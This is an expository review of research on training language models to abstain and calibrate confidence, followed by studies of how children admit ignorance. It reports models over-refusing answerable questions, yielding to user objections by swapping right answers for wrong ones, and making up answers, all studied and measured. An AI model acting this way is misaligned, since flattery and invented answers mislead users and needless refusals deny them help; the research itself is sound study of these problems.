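The remedy lets the teacher guide the answer but sets the confidence from the student's own record. The student answers the question several times, and eight attempts were enough. If two of the eight are right, the trainer replaces the confidence in the student's reply with "25%" and also writes that figure in the information shown to the teacher. Distillation then proceeds as usual. One limitation is that the 25% applies to the question as a whole, so the answers "Oslo" and "Bergen" would both get it even if the student chose Oslo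 twice as often.

Extra information doesn't always improve the answers either. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that saw a full solution with teachers that saw only the answer, a named strategy, a general way to frame the problem, or the problem's category. The best choice varied with the student's size and the task, and they conclude that a teacher should see only what its student can act on. A student that doesn't know a birthday can act on a reminder that it may abstain, but not on the date.

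### Distilling permission to abstain

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) built this kind of teacher by freezing a copy of the student and adding two sentences to its prompt, telling it to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. The training set was a single question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question leaves out the initial rate. In each of ten rounds, the student wrote 32 replies, the teacher graded every token, and training updated the student's parameters. Li and Gu never told either copy that the question had no answer.

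They tested the models on 744 questions in maths, history and science, of which 404 were unanswerable. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| None, but with the teacher's prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
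| 672 unanswerable questions | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| The payphone question only | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The student became better at abstaining than its teacher. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about as much as refusals rose, so most of those refusals probably replaced correct answers.

The claim that one example beats a thousand depends on the example. Training on the payphone question alone gave an overall accuracy of 87%, compared with 83% for the mixed set. Li and Gu also trained on six other unanswerable questions, one at a time. Four gave 82% to 84%, and two barely helped. A safer conclusion is that one suitable question can do roughly as well as the mixed set. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, peaked at the fourth update and ended below the score it got from the prompt alone.

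The missing information does seem to be what the model learns from. When Li and Gu put the initial rate back and trained on the otherwise identical question, the model handled only 45.8% of unanswerable questions correctly. Training on the incomplete question did not change the model's ability to spot a gap. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after, with an AUROC of about 0.96. But among replies whose reasoning noted a gap, the share that still gave an unsupported answer fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

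This is the most direct evidence that correction can teach abstention, but it concerns faulty questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, as does Shi and colleagues' repair. Li and Gu acknowledge that the method needs a teacher that already responds to the instruction to abstain. If the prompted copy doesn't detect that it is guessing, they expect the student will need a stronger teacher or a way to look up facts.

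### Learning from written critiques

A teacher can also explain in words why the model's confidence was wrong, much as metacognitive feedback does for children. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o then compared each answer with a reference solution and wrote a critique. One question asked whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. The model wrongly said no, with 50% confidence. GPT-4o pointed out the doubts in the model's reasoning and suggested a confidence of about 20%. The model then learned to write such critiques of its own answers by ordinary imitation.

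The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence before and after this training:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| Several facts combined | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.261 | 0.176 |
| Maths | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.480 | 0.432 |

Critiques helped when the model had written out several steps of reasoning, but made almost no difference when the answer was a single fact. This makes sense because an answer such as "2 June" contains no steps for a critic to question. Zong and colleagues also prompted models to criticise themselves without any training, which worsened calibration on factual questions. They stress that one student model became better calibrated than GPT-4o at maths, but its calibration error was already lower than GPT-4o's before training.

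There is very little direct evidence that correction teaches a model to admit it has never learned a fact. Li and Gu trained models to abstain on faulty questions, and used only one model family, with at most 8 billion parameters. Zong and colleagues tested single facts, but they measured confidence instead of abstention and found no real benefit.

### Giving in when the user objects

Models already change their answers readily when a user objects, but often for the wrong reasons. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The challenges followed four scripts: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a claim that everyone else disagreed.

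| After the objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| Replaced a right answer with a wrong one | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Withdrew a right answer without giving another | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 12.5% | 14.0% |

If a model like Qwen starts with 47 right answers out of 100, these rates imply that objecting to every answer would lose about 20 of the right ones and gain about seven new ones. The models seldom admitted ignorance when challenged. They usually replaced one confident answer with another, so a user who objects to "2 June" may get "15 September". The most effective script differed by model. Qwen changed its answer most often after "Are you sure?" and Llama after the emotional appeal.

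Larger models also change their answers when challenged, though the measured rates vary widely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false claims from the user changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 abandoned correct judgements in 18% of trials. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after "Are you sure?".

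Some of this variation comes from how researchers measure yielding. Aamir and Bin Adil found that checking whether a reply contains the right answer understates the rate of yielding by 18 to 24 percentage points, because a model often mentions the right answer while abandoning it.

A convincing argument misleads a model more than a bare objection does. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers put a wrong answer to a probability problem in the prompt. Performance fell by 34% when they supported it with reasoning from another model's mistake, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of justification.

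Models sometimes change their answers even when nobody objects. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models an opening answer, usually a moral verdict, and compared the effect of an objection with that of a neutral remark. At one early stage of training, OLMo-3 7B dropped its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Without this comparison, a researcher would blame the objection for changes that would have happened anyway.

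Huang and Cai followed 30 series of models through training and found that most already gave in before post-training began. Post-training then raised or lowered the rate, typically by about 0.11. This counts against the common view that preference training creates the tendency to give in, although preference training largely determines which questions a finished model gives in on.

Whether a model should change its mind depends on how much the objection reveals. Let a be the chance that the user objects to a right answer, and b the chance that they object to a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

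odds of being right after the objection = odds before × a/b.

Suppose the model is 80% sure its answer is right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the user is an expert who objects to 10% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, an objection lowers the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%, and the model should back down. If the user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model should remain 80% sure.

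Correction data can easily teach the wrong value of a/b. If the teacher objects only to wrong answers, a is zero in training, and a model that imitates the corrected conversations learns to treat any objection as proof that it was wrong. Ordinary users sometimes object to correct answers too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that someone who doubts a correct answer is also the least able to notice that the retraction is wrong.

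One precaution is to include mistaken objections in the training data, with target replies in which the model politely keeps its correct answer. Another is to remove the objection before training, as Song and colleagues do with their comments.

If a model has guessed that Tennby was born on 2 June, the honest reply to "Are you sure?" is "No, I was guessing", which was already true before the user asked. A trainer can test whether the model has learned to admit error by raising the same objection to dates it reliably gets right, such as Linnaeus's birthday, and to dates it has guessed. If it has, it will withdraw only the guesses. Withdrawing both kinds of date would show that it has learned to yield to the user.

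## Comparing the routes and choosing an order

Most experiments so far have tested one or two methods on one model, so one method can look better than another only because its model was better. A few research groups avoid this problem by training copies of the same model with different methods. They disagree about which method works best, mainly because they measured different things. Their results also matter for the order of training, because a model can learn to say "I don't know" in one stage and stop saying it in the next.

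### Imitation against preferences

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on trivia. They asked the model each question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. Yang and colleagues had required only one right answer in ten. Cheng, Sun and colleagues trained the imitation copy to answer each known question with one of the model's own right answers and each unknown question with a fixed refusal.

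For the preference methods, Cheng and colleagues first trained a copy of the model by imitation on half of this data, then paired its replies to the questions in the other half. They ranked a right answer above a refusal on known questions and a refusal above a wrong answer on unknown ones, so the preferences came from an answer key rather than human raters. They used the pairs for DPO and PPO. A third method, best-of-ten, involved no further training and used PPO's reward model to choose among ten replies.

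The table gives shares of all test questions. A "proper refusal" is a refusal of an unknown question, and the last row, calculated from the labels, shows what a model would score by refusing everything:

| Method | Trivia: right | Trivia: proper refusals | Trivia: total | Google questions: right | Google questions: proper refusals | Google questions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% |
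| Imitation | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 23.1% | 42.1% | 65.2% |
| Imitation, then best-of-ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 20.6% | 47.4% | 68.0% |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

Imitation alone made the model far too cautious. It refused about 43% of the trivia questions that it had originally answered correctly ten times out of ten. Adding DPO raised correct answers by nearly 11 points but lowered proper refusals by about 8 points.

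On questions typed into Google, which none of the training data included, imitation had a higher total than all three preference methods. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which they say encourages the model to answer. But a model that refused every question would have beaten every method in the table, because three quarters of these questions counted as unknown. The total also counts a refusal as correct even on a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten. The reversal therefore shows that the model trained by imitation was more cautious, not that it was a better judge of its own knowledge.

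Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on labels made for other models. Wrongful refusals rose from 19% to 28% of all questions with labels made for Mistral 7B, and to 36% with labels made for Baichuan2 7B. Both models had more questions labelled unknown than Llama did, so Llama learned to refuse questions it could answer.

### Confidence that jumps from no to yes

Xie and colleagues measured probabilities instead of refusals. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps each on the same material, which covered classification, school maths and trivia. It included examples in which the model had to judge its own answer with "yes" or "no". On classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On the others, it was the probability of "yes". These are averages over seven tests:

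| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the average results are less negative. Both methods reduced average calibration error, largely because accuracy rose, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. DPO was also at a disadvantage on maths and trivia because the rejected reply in every pair was an empty string, so no pair contrasted a right answer with a wrong one.

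GRPO's remaining problem follows from the reward. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model says "yes" with probability q. A correct judgement earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so the expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.6, the expected reward equals 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1. The reward trains the model to answer with certainty, "yes" whenever p is above one half and "no" whenever it is below. Imitation instead minimises −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p.

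The trivia results match this closely. Xie and colleagues sorted the questions by confidence into ten equal groups, and the middle groups looked like this:

| Group, from least confident | Original: accuracy and confidence | Imitation: accuracy and confidence | GRPO: accuracy and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 |
| Fifth | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 |
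| Sixth | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 |
| Seventh | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 |

The original model's confidence jumped from low to high at an accuracy of about 30%. GRPO moved the jump to about 50%, the point set by the reward. The GRPO copy became quite good at judging whether an answer was more likely right than wrong, but its confidence was useless to a trainer who needs a threshold of 0.9.

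Xie and colleagues show the practical drawback with a program that looks up documents whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the imitation copy. With the imitation copy and a threshold of 0.7, the program got 95% of the possible accuracy gain while looking up 58% of questions.

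### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports a similar contrast in Qwen3 models of three sizes, which the researchers trained on 500 examples per task. These are averages for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, over two multiple-choice tests and two tests of spotting unsafe requests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
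|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 0.142 |
| Imitation | 87.0% | 0.053 |
| GRPO | 88.3% | 0.110 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 88.8% | 0.065 |

The imitation copy answered immediately, whereas the GRPO copy reasoned first. The reasoning probably accounts for some of GRPO's higher accuracy, and it also changes what the probability of the answer means. In 95% to almost 100% of the original models' replies, the answer had a probability above 0.99 by the time the reasoning ended. GRPO could not reward replies with moderate confidence because the models almost never wrote any.

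To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning in a reply with text from another question that led to a different option. The models switched to that option at least 92% of the time, still giving it a probability close to 1. The final token evidently copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct.

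The calibration term in the last row acts on that token alone. When the answer is right, training pushes its probability towards 1. When the answer is wrong, training pushes the probabilities towards an even spread over the options. This helps, but the term is not a proper scoring rule. If the model is right with probability p and there are K options, the best confidence under this rule is p + (1 − p)/K. With two options and p = 0.6, that is 0.8, so the term trains the model to be somewhat overconfident.

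In Li and colleagues' experiment on maths problems, token-by-token correction produced the best confidence estimates before reasoning. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.59, lower than the copy trained with correction but higher than the copies trained with imitation or correctness reward, so those two methods had made the estimates worse.

A program can save computation by abandoning a solution when the model's confidence drops during reasoning. Li and colleagues say imitation gives the best confidence signal for this, but the results are mixed. When the program kept only 30% of the usual number of tokens, accuracy on a 2024 competition rose from 18.8% to 26.9% for the imitation copy, from 20.8% to 26.5% for the correction copy and from 21.6% to 22.9% for the reward copy. On a larger and easier set of problems, the correction copy gained more than the imitation copy, rising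 from 72.6% to 79.2% while the imitation copy rose from 68.5% to 73.2%.

Correctness reward gave better results after reasoning, when the program voted among only the solutions with the highest confidence. Li and colleagues found the reason by tracking confidence through each solution. In the copy trained with the reward, confidence started out equal for right and wrong solutions and then diverged. The copy trained with correction became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones towards the end.

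Ignoring the last 40% of each solution reduced the harm to the correction copy, but a vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions still got only 55.0% right, compared with 58.5% for a vote among all of them. Li and colleagues chose which part of a solution to use by looking at the 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems and was also one of their tests.

For the question about Tennby's birthday, the early signal matters most, because there is little to reason about and a program has to decide whether to let the model answer or send it to look for the local history. That favours interactive correction, if a result from maths problems also holds for factual questions.

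### Why the verdicts differ

Cheng and colleagues counted refusals, while the other three groups read probabilities that users never see. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, the GRPO copy scores poorly on calibration for trivia because its confidence is all-or-nothing, but a program that abstained whenever that confidence fell below one half would still make sensible decisions.

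Some types of question also favour certain methods. In a multiple-choice test, the model learns to imitate the answer letter, so the training loss is a proper scoring rule for the same probability that the researchers later measure. Good calibration is therefore almost to be expected. Good calibration on such a test doesn't answer Schulman's objection, which concerns facts that the model has to supply itself, such as a birthday.

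The rewards matter as much as the algorithm. Xie and colleagues rewarded only right judgements and right answers, as did the plain GRPO runs on the larger Qwen3 models. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the same kind of training and reached a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions. The evidence against reinforcement learning therefore counts mostly against right-or-wrong rewards.

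The starting model also matters. Xie and colleagues note that Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning and that its confidence was close to 0 or 1 on most questions. Its calibration was therefore unlikely to get much worse with more of the same reward, and imitation could improve it a lot. Their result shows that imitation can restore calibration after reinforcement learning, but not that a trainer should use imitation alone.

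### Must imitation come first?

Two experiments tested Goldberg's advice to begin with a little imitation, so that there are abstentions to reward, and they got different answers.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to refuse questions with missing information or false premises and to explain what was wrong with them. For imitation, they used 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3. They then applied GRPO to maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. A refusal of an unanswerable question earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if a second model accepted the explanation. They also tried each stage alone:

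| Training | Right on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Reward only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Imitation, then reward | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Longer imitation, no reward | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

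Here the reward worked without imitation. Imitation beforehand added only three points to the refusal rate, but it raised correct explanations from 8.5% to 55.1%. A model can produce a refusal by chance much more easily than a good explanation of which number is missing. Longer imitation produced the most refusals and explanations, but accuracy on answerable questions was ten points lower than with the two-stage model.

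Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found the opposite on open maths questions. They used a small IBM model, Granite 3.3 2B, and gave it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. They first trained one copy to imitate answers, a random 30% of which were "I don't know". For another copy's imitation training, they followed R-Tuning and used "I don't know" wherever the original model had been wrong.

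| Training | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with permission to abstain | – | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reward only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random "I don't know", then reward | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Targeted "I don't know", then reward | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The results of the two experiments can be reconciled by comparing how often each model abstained before training. Liang and colleagues' model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions. If that rate were the same for every question, a group of eight replies would contain at least one refusal 55% of the time. Granite abstained on 0.03% of the maths questions, so only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. On multiple-choice medical questions, which listed "I don't know" as an option, Granite began at 6.6%, and there the reward alone did change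 its behaviour.

Jha and colleagues conclude that imitation partly solves the problem, since the random version halved the original model's wrong answers and lost only about ten points of right ones. Compared with the reward-only copy, though, the random version had 31 points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.9 times the credit for a right one. With a penalty that large, both copies would score far below zero, and a model that refused every question would beat them. The test had only about 100 questions, but the gap in right answers is too large to be chance.

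Surprisingly, random labels did better here than labels fitted to the model. Jha and colleagues suspect that the targeted data contained too many admissions of ignorance. About 60% of its answers were "I don't know", and the model never recovered during the reward stage. They propose keeping the share to 20% or 30%. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment is the fairer test of whether targeting helps, because it used equal numbers of random and targeted admissions.

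The reward for abstaining also needs to suit the model. On the medical questions, a reward of 0.3 led Qwen3-4B to abstain on 41% and cut its wrong answers from 27% before training to 10%. The same reward led Granite to abstain on every question. A reward of 0.3 sets the threshold at 0.65 by the earlier formula, and Granite was right less than half the time.

Liang and colleagues' reward has a different weakness. It teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, but it may also encourage the model to make up answers to answerable ones. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost a point. Liang and colleagues added this penalty because the model refused 36% of answerable questions without it. Tennby's birthday is an answerable question, so an invented date would score better than admitting ignorance.

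### How much the reward stage adds

*TIAR* compares five ways of training two models with 8 billion parameters, all using the same 656 factual questions. Its own method modifies GRPO. After the algorithm has calculated each reply's advantage, TIAR adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention, where p is the share of right answers among the replies that attempted one. In the earlier example of Tennby's university, with two right answers and five wrong ones, p is 2/7, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises by 0.43. On an easy question the adjustment is negative and discourages abstaining. Changing the reward instead would shift the group's average and weaken the signal for right answers to hard questions.

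The researchers tested the models on AbstentionBench. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. The table averages six of the benchmark's datasets, one from each category:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 75.1 | 65.1% | 85.6 | 93.9% |
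| Imitation of selected own answers | 77.8 | 67.3% | 81.1 | 83.0% |
| DPO | 76.4 | 64.7% | 85.3 | 93.0% |
| TruthRL | 77.8 | 70.7% | 86.0 | 94.6% |
| TIAR | 78.2 | 70.6% | 85.3 | 93.7% |

With Llama, the two reinforcement-learning methods were about five points more accurate than R-Tuning and abstained somewhat better. With Qwen, R-Tuning was within a point of both. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise. The abstract claims that TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but on these datasets it leads outright in one with Llama and two with Qwen. Someone training a model like Qwen3-8B could reasonably try well-targeted imitation first, since it takes less compute, and add reinforcement learning only if the model over-refuses on new questions.

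### A later stage can undo an earlier one

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared released models that share a base model but had different post-training. One group consisted of ordinary chat models. Another had learned by imitation from the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and a third had gone on from there to reinforcement learning. These are the results for the versions with 32 billion parameters:

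| Measure | Chat model | Imitation of reasoning | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on competition maths | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| ECE on SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy on SimpleQA | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Questions declined on two factual tests | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

On maths, stated confidence became better calibrated at each step. On factual questions, the model had almost entirely stopped abstaining after imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model made up answers instead, and was right on only 3.7% of the questions it attempted that the chat model had declined.

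Here, the loss of abstention came with imitation, although reinforcement learning gets much of the blame for such losses and Shi and colleagues did observe it reducing abstention. The imitation-trained models may never have learned to abstain in the first place, because they started from the base model and not from the chat model. Either way, training on demonstrations of reasoning didn't teach them to admit ignorance.

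The same danger applies to the final round of imitation that Xie and colleagues recommend after reinforcement learning. For each trivia question in their training set, they sampled answers until one matched the reference. The data could therefore include a lucky correct answer to a question the model nearly always gets wrong, and it included no abstentions. They didn't test whether the finished model would still say "I don't know". A trainer who wants to keep that ability should include the model's own warranted abstentions in this stage.

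These experiments suggest the following order:

1. Ask the model each training question several times, and record how often it is right and how often it abstains.
2. If it almost never abstains, give it a short round of imitation, using its own right answers and a moderate share of refusals on questions it fails. On-policy correction by a copy of the model that has permission to abstain, as in Li and Gu's experiment, might do the same job.
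3. Train with a reward that ranks a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. If a program will apply the threshold, reward stated confidence with a Brier score instead.
4. If the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, finish with imitation of the model's own replies, including abstentions, and of correct "yes" or "no" judgements about them.
5. After every stage, test for made-up answers and for refusals of questions that the original model could answer.

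None of these groups ran the whole sequence and then measured both abstention and calibration. The second and third steps have the most support, while support for the fourth comes mainly from one experiment with one small model. A trainer can skip the second step if the model already abstains on a few per cent of the questions it fails, since Liang and colleagues' reward worked on a model that started at that level.

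### What released models reveal

Comparing commercial models might seem an easier way to find out which training works. *TIAR* includes figures for three models from late 2025 on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time:

| Model | Abstained when it should have | Abstentions that were warranted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.4% | 63.6% |
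| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 76.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 19.6% | 100% | 81.8% |

Of the three models, the more accurate ones were less likely to abstain when they should have. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 100 questions, and newer models have since replaced all three. Accuracy figures for newer models don't show by themselves how often those models answer wrongly instead of abstaining. If wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, Claude Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience could give a score anywhere from 36, if it got all the other questions wrong, to 68, if it abstained on them.

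Even complete figures wouldn't show which training method caused an improvement. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined more of them, whereas they found that abstention fell in open reasoning models. OpenAI may have penalised wrong answers, added demonstrations of refusal or changed the pre-training data, and any of these could produce the difference. To identify the cause, outsiders would need copies of the model from before and after each training stage. The developers of Tülu 3 released such copies, but large commercial developers generally don't.

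## How children come to admit that they do not know

Psychologists can ask questions that children cannot answer, change the wording or the person asking, and count how often the children say "I don't know". The wording and the person asking make a large difference, which suggests that a child who makes up an answer may well have noticed that they don't know it. Psychologists cannot, however, copy a child before and after a lesson, as developers can copy a model.

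### Confabulation and its neighbours

Confabulation is the clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory and is given without intent to deceive. It is a symptom of some brain injuries and diseases. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, may spend the morning on the ward and then sincerely describe having gone to the market that morning.

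Healthy children can give false answers for other reasons. Suppose a visitor brings a closed bag to a classroom. A week later an adult asks a child what was in it, and the child wrongly says "a puppet". The answer could be any of these:

| Kind of answer | What the child believes | How the answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | There was a puppet | The child's own memory fills the gap |
| Guess | There may have been a puppet | The child picks something plausible |
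| Pretence | There was no puppet, and the adult knows it's a game | The child is playing |
| Lie | There was no puppet | The child wants the adult to believe there was |
| Suggested false memory | There was a puppet | Someone else mentioned or implied one |

A wish to please the adult can lead a child to do several of these things, such as guessing or going along with a suggestion.

*Children's uncertain responses when testifying about alleged sexual abuse in Scottish courts* (2018) cites experiments in which adults and children who were forced to guess in reply to misleading questions tended to assert the wrong information in later interviews. Eyewitness researchers sometimes use "confabulation" more loosely, for errors in a healthy witness's report. *Eye-closure increases children's memory accuracy for visual material* counted confabulations of this sort in children and found very few.

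Most of the studies below count how often children answer when they should have said they didn't know. This count includes guesses, even those made to please the adult, but doesn't show whether the child believed the answer. Studies in which an adult hides a toy come closer to measuring belief, because researchers ask children whether they know where or what it is. In interviews with misleading questions, the count can also include answers that the questions suggested. None of the studies was designed to measure clinical confabulation, pretence or lying.

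### Silly questions and unanswerable ones

In 1980, the psychologists Hughes and Grieve asked children nonsensical questions. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) report in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* that the children tried to answer without showing any doubt or asking what the questions meant.

The same three researchers had already found, in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?* (2000), that the wording of a question affects whether children try to answer it. They asked children aged five to eight a mix of sensible and nonsensical questions. The children tried to answer three quarters of the nonsensical yes-or-no questions, but only a small proportion of open ones such as "What do feet have for breakfast?" Three weeks later, the same children were nearly always right when they judged which questions were silly, so they had apparently been able to spot the nonsense when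 they were first asked.

All the nonsensical yes/no questions in that experiment compared two things, so the comparisons might have caused the difference. A second experiment used both kinds of question with and without comparisons, and the yes/no questions still got far more answers.

Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since a child who says "no" when asked whether a jumper is angrier than a tree may simply be rejecting the idea. *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) found that four- and five-year-olds tended to say "no" to yes/no questions they couldn't understand, whereas two-year-olds tended to say "yes" to yes/no questions generally. The figure of three quarters may therefore overstate how often children were making things up. But not every answer was "no", since Waterman (2024) reports in *From the archive* a consensus that jumpers are angrier.

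A cleaner test is to ask a sensible question that the child lacks the information to answer. In *Interviewing children and adults* (2001), Waterman, Blades and Spencer told two short stories to 128 children aged five to nine and 23 adults, then asked them questions, half of which could not be answered from the stories. Nearly everyone answered the answerable questions correctly. When an unanswerable question began with a word such as "who" or "what", most children and adults correctly said they didn't know. When it called for a yes or no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults answered yes or no.

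One explanation is that a child who remembers nothing can still answer a yes/no question, because the question supplies the possible answers. Some open questions are almost as easy to guess at. In *Don't know responding in young maltreated children* (2021), McWilliams, Williams and colleagues showed videos to 301 maltreated children aged four to seven and then questioned them. The children guessed more when asked for a colour or a number than when asked for other details. A child who can't remember a hat can still say it was red. McWilliams and colleagues argue that the youngest children admit ignorance if no answer comes to mind, but claim to know if they can produce any answer, even a pure guess.

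### Who is asking

Parents and teachers often know the answers to the questions they ask children, and may encourage them to guess. A child who treats every question as this kind of test has little reason to say "I don't know".

In *Indicating when you do not know the answer* (2004), Waterman, Blades and Spencer staged an event for 149 children aged five to nine. An interviewer who had been at the event later questioned some of the children, and one who had been absent questioned the others. Children were more likely to say "don't know" to unanswerable questions when the interviewer had been absent. They also correctly admitted not knowing more often in response to open questions than to yes/no questions.

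Repeating a question can make children's answers less accurate. *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006) describes 136 children aged five, seven and nine who watched a live 15-minute presentation. A week later an interviewer asked them 20 questions, three times each. Their accuracy on unanswerable questions fell with repetition, and they changed their answers to these questions more often than to answerable ones.

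Children's responses also seem to depend on what they think the adult knows. In an experiment from *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, an adult responded to children's guesses with a neutral query. When the adult seemed to know the right answer, 14 of 22 children switched to a different guess, compared with 7 of 22 when the adult seemed ignorant. With so few children, the result is borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.034 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test gives about 0.07. However, three further experiments pointed the same way. Switching makes sense if a knowledgeable adult asks again only after a mistake, but a child who switches is still guessing rather than admitting ignorance.

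### Do children know that they don't know?

Children may guess because they think they know. Researchers test this by controlling what a child sees. If a child watches a toy go into a box, the right answer to "Do you know what's inside?" is "yes". If the child has seen no toys, the right answer is "no". By about age four, children usually get both right. Partial ignorance is harder for them. In this case, the child sees two toys and knows that one of them is in the box, but not which.

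When Rohwer, Kloo and Perner studied this case in 2012, children under six tended to say they knew what was in the box. In one experiment, they admitted ignorance in only 22% of such trials. Rohwer and colleagues concluded that children don't fully understand where their knowledge comes from until about age six. The pattern also fits McWilliams and colleagues' explanation for guessing, because seeing the two toys gives the child an answer to offer.

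In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of testing what 18 three-year-olds and 18 four-year-olds knew about their own ignorance. In the first task, an adult called Max wanted to know what was in a box, and the child could tell him or let the experimenter do it. In the second, the experimenter asked the child directly, "Do you know what's inside the box or do you not know?"

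The children agreed to tell Max in 63% of trials when they had seen the toy go in, 47% when they had seen two possible toys and 33% when they had seen none. When asked directly about the two-toy case, they mostly claimed to know more than they did. Kim and colleagues conclude that children have some sense of their ignorance before they can report it.

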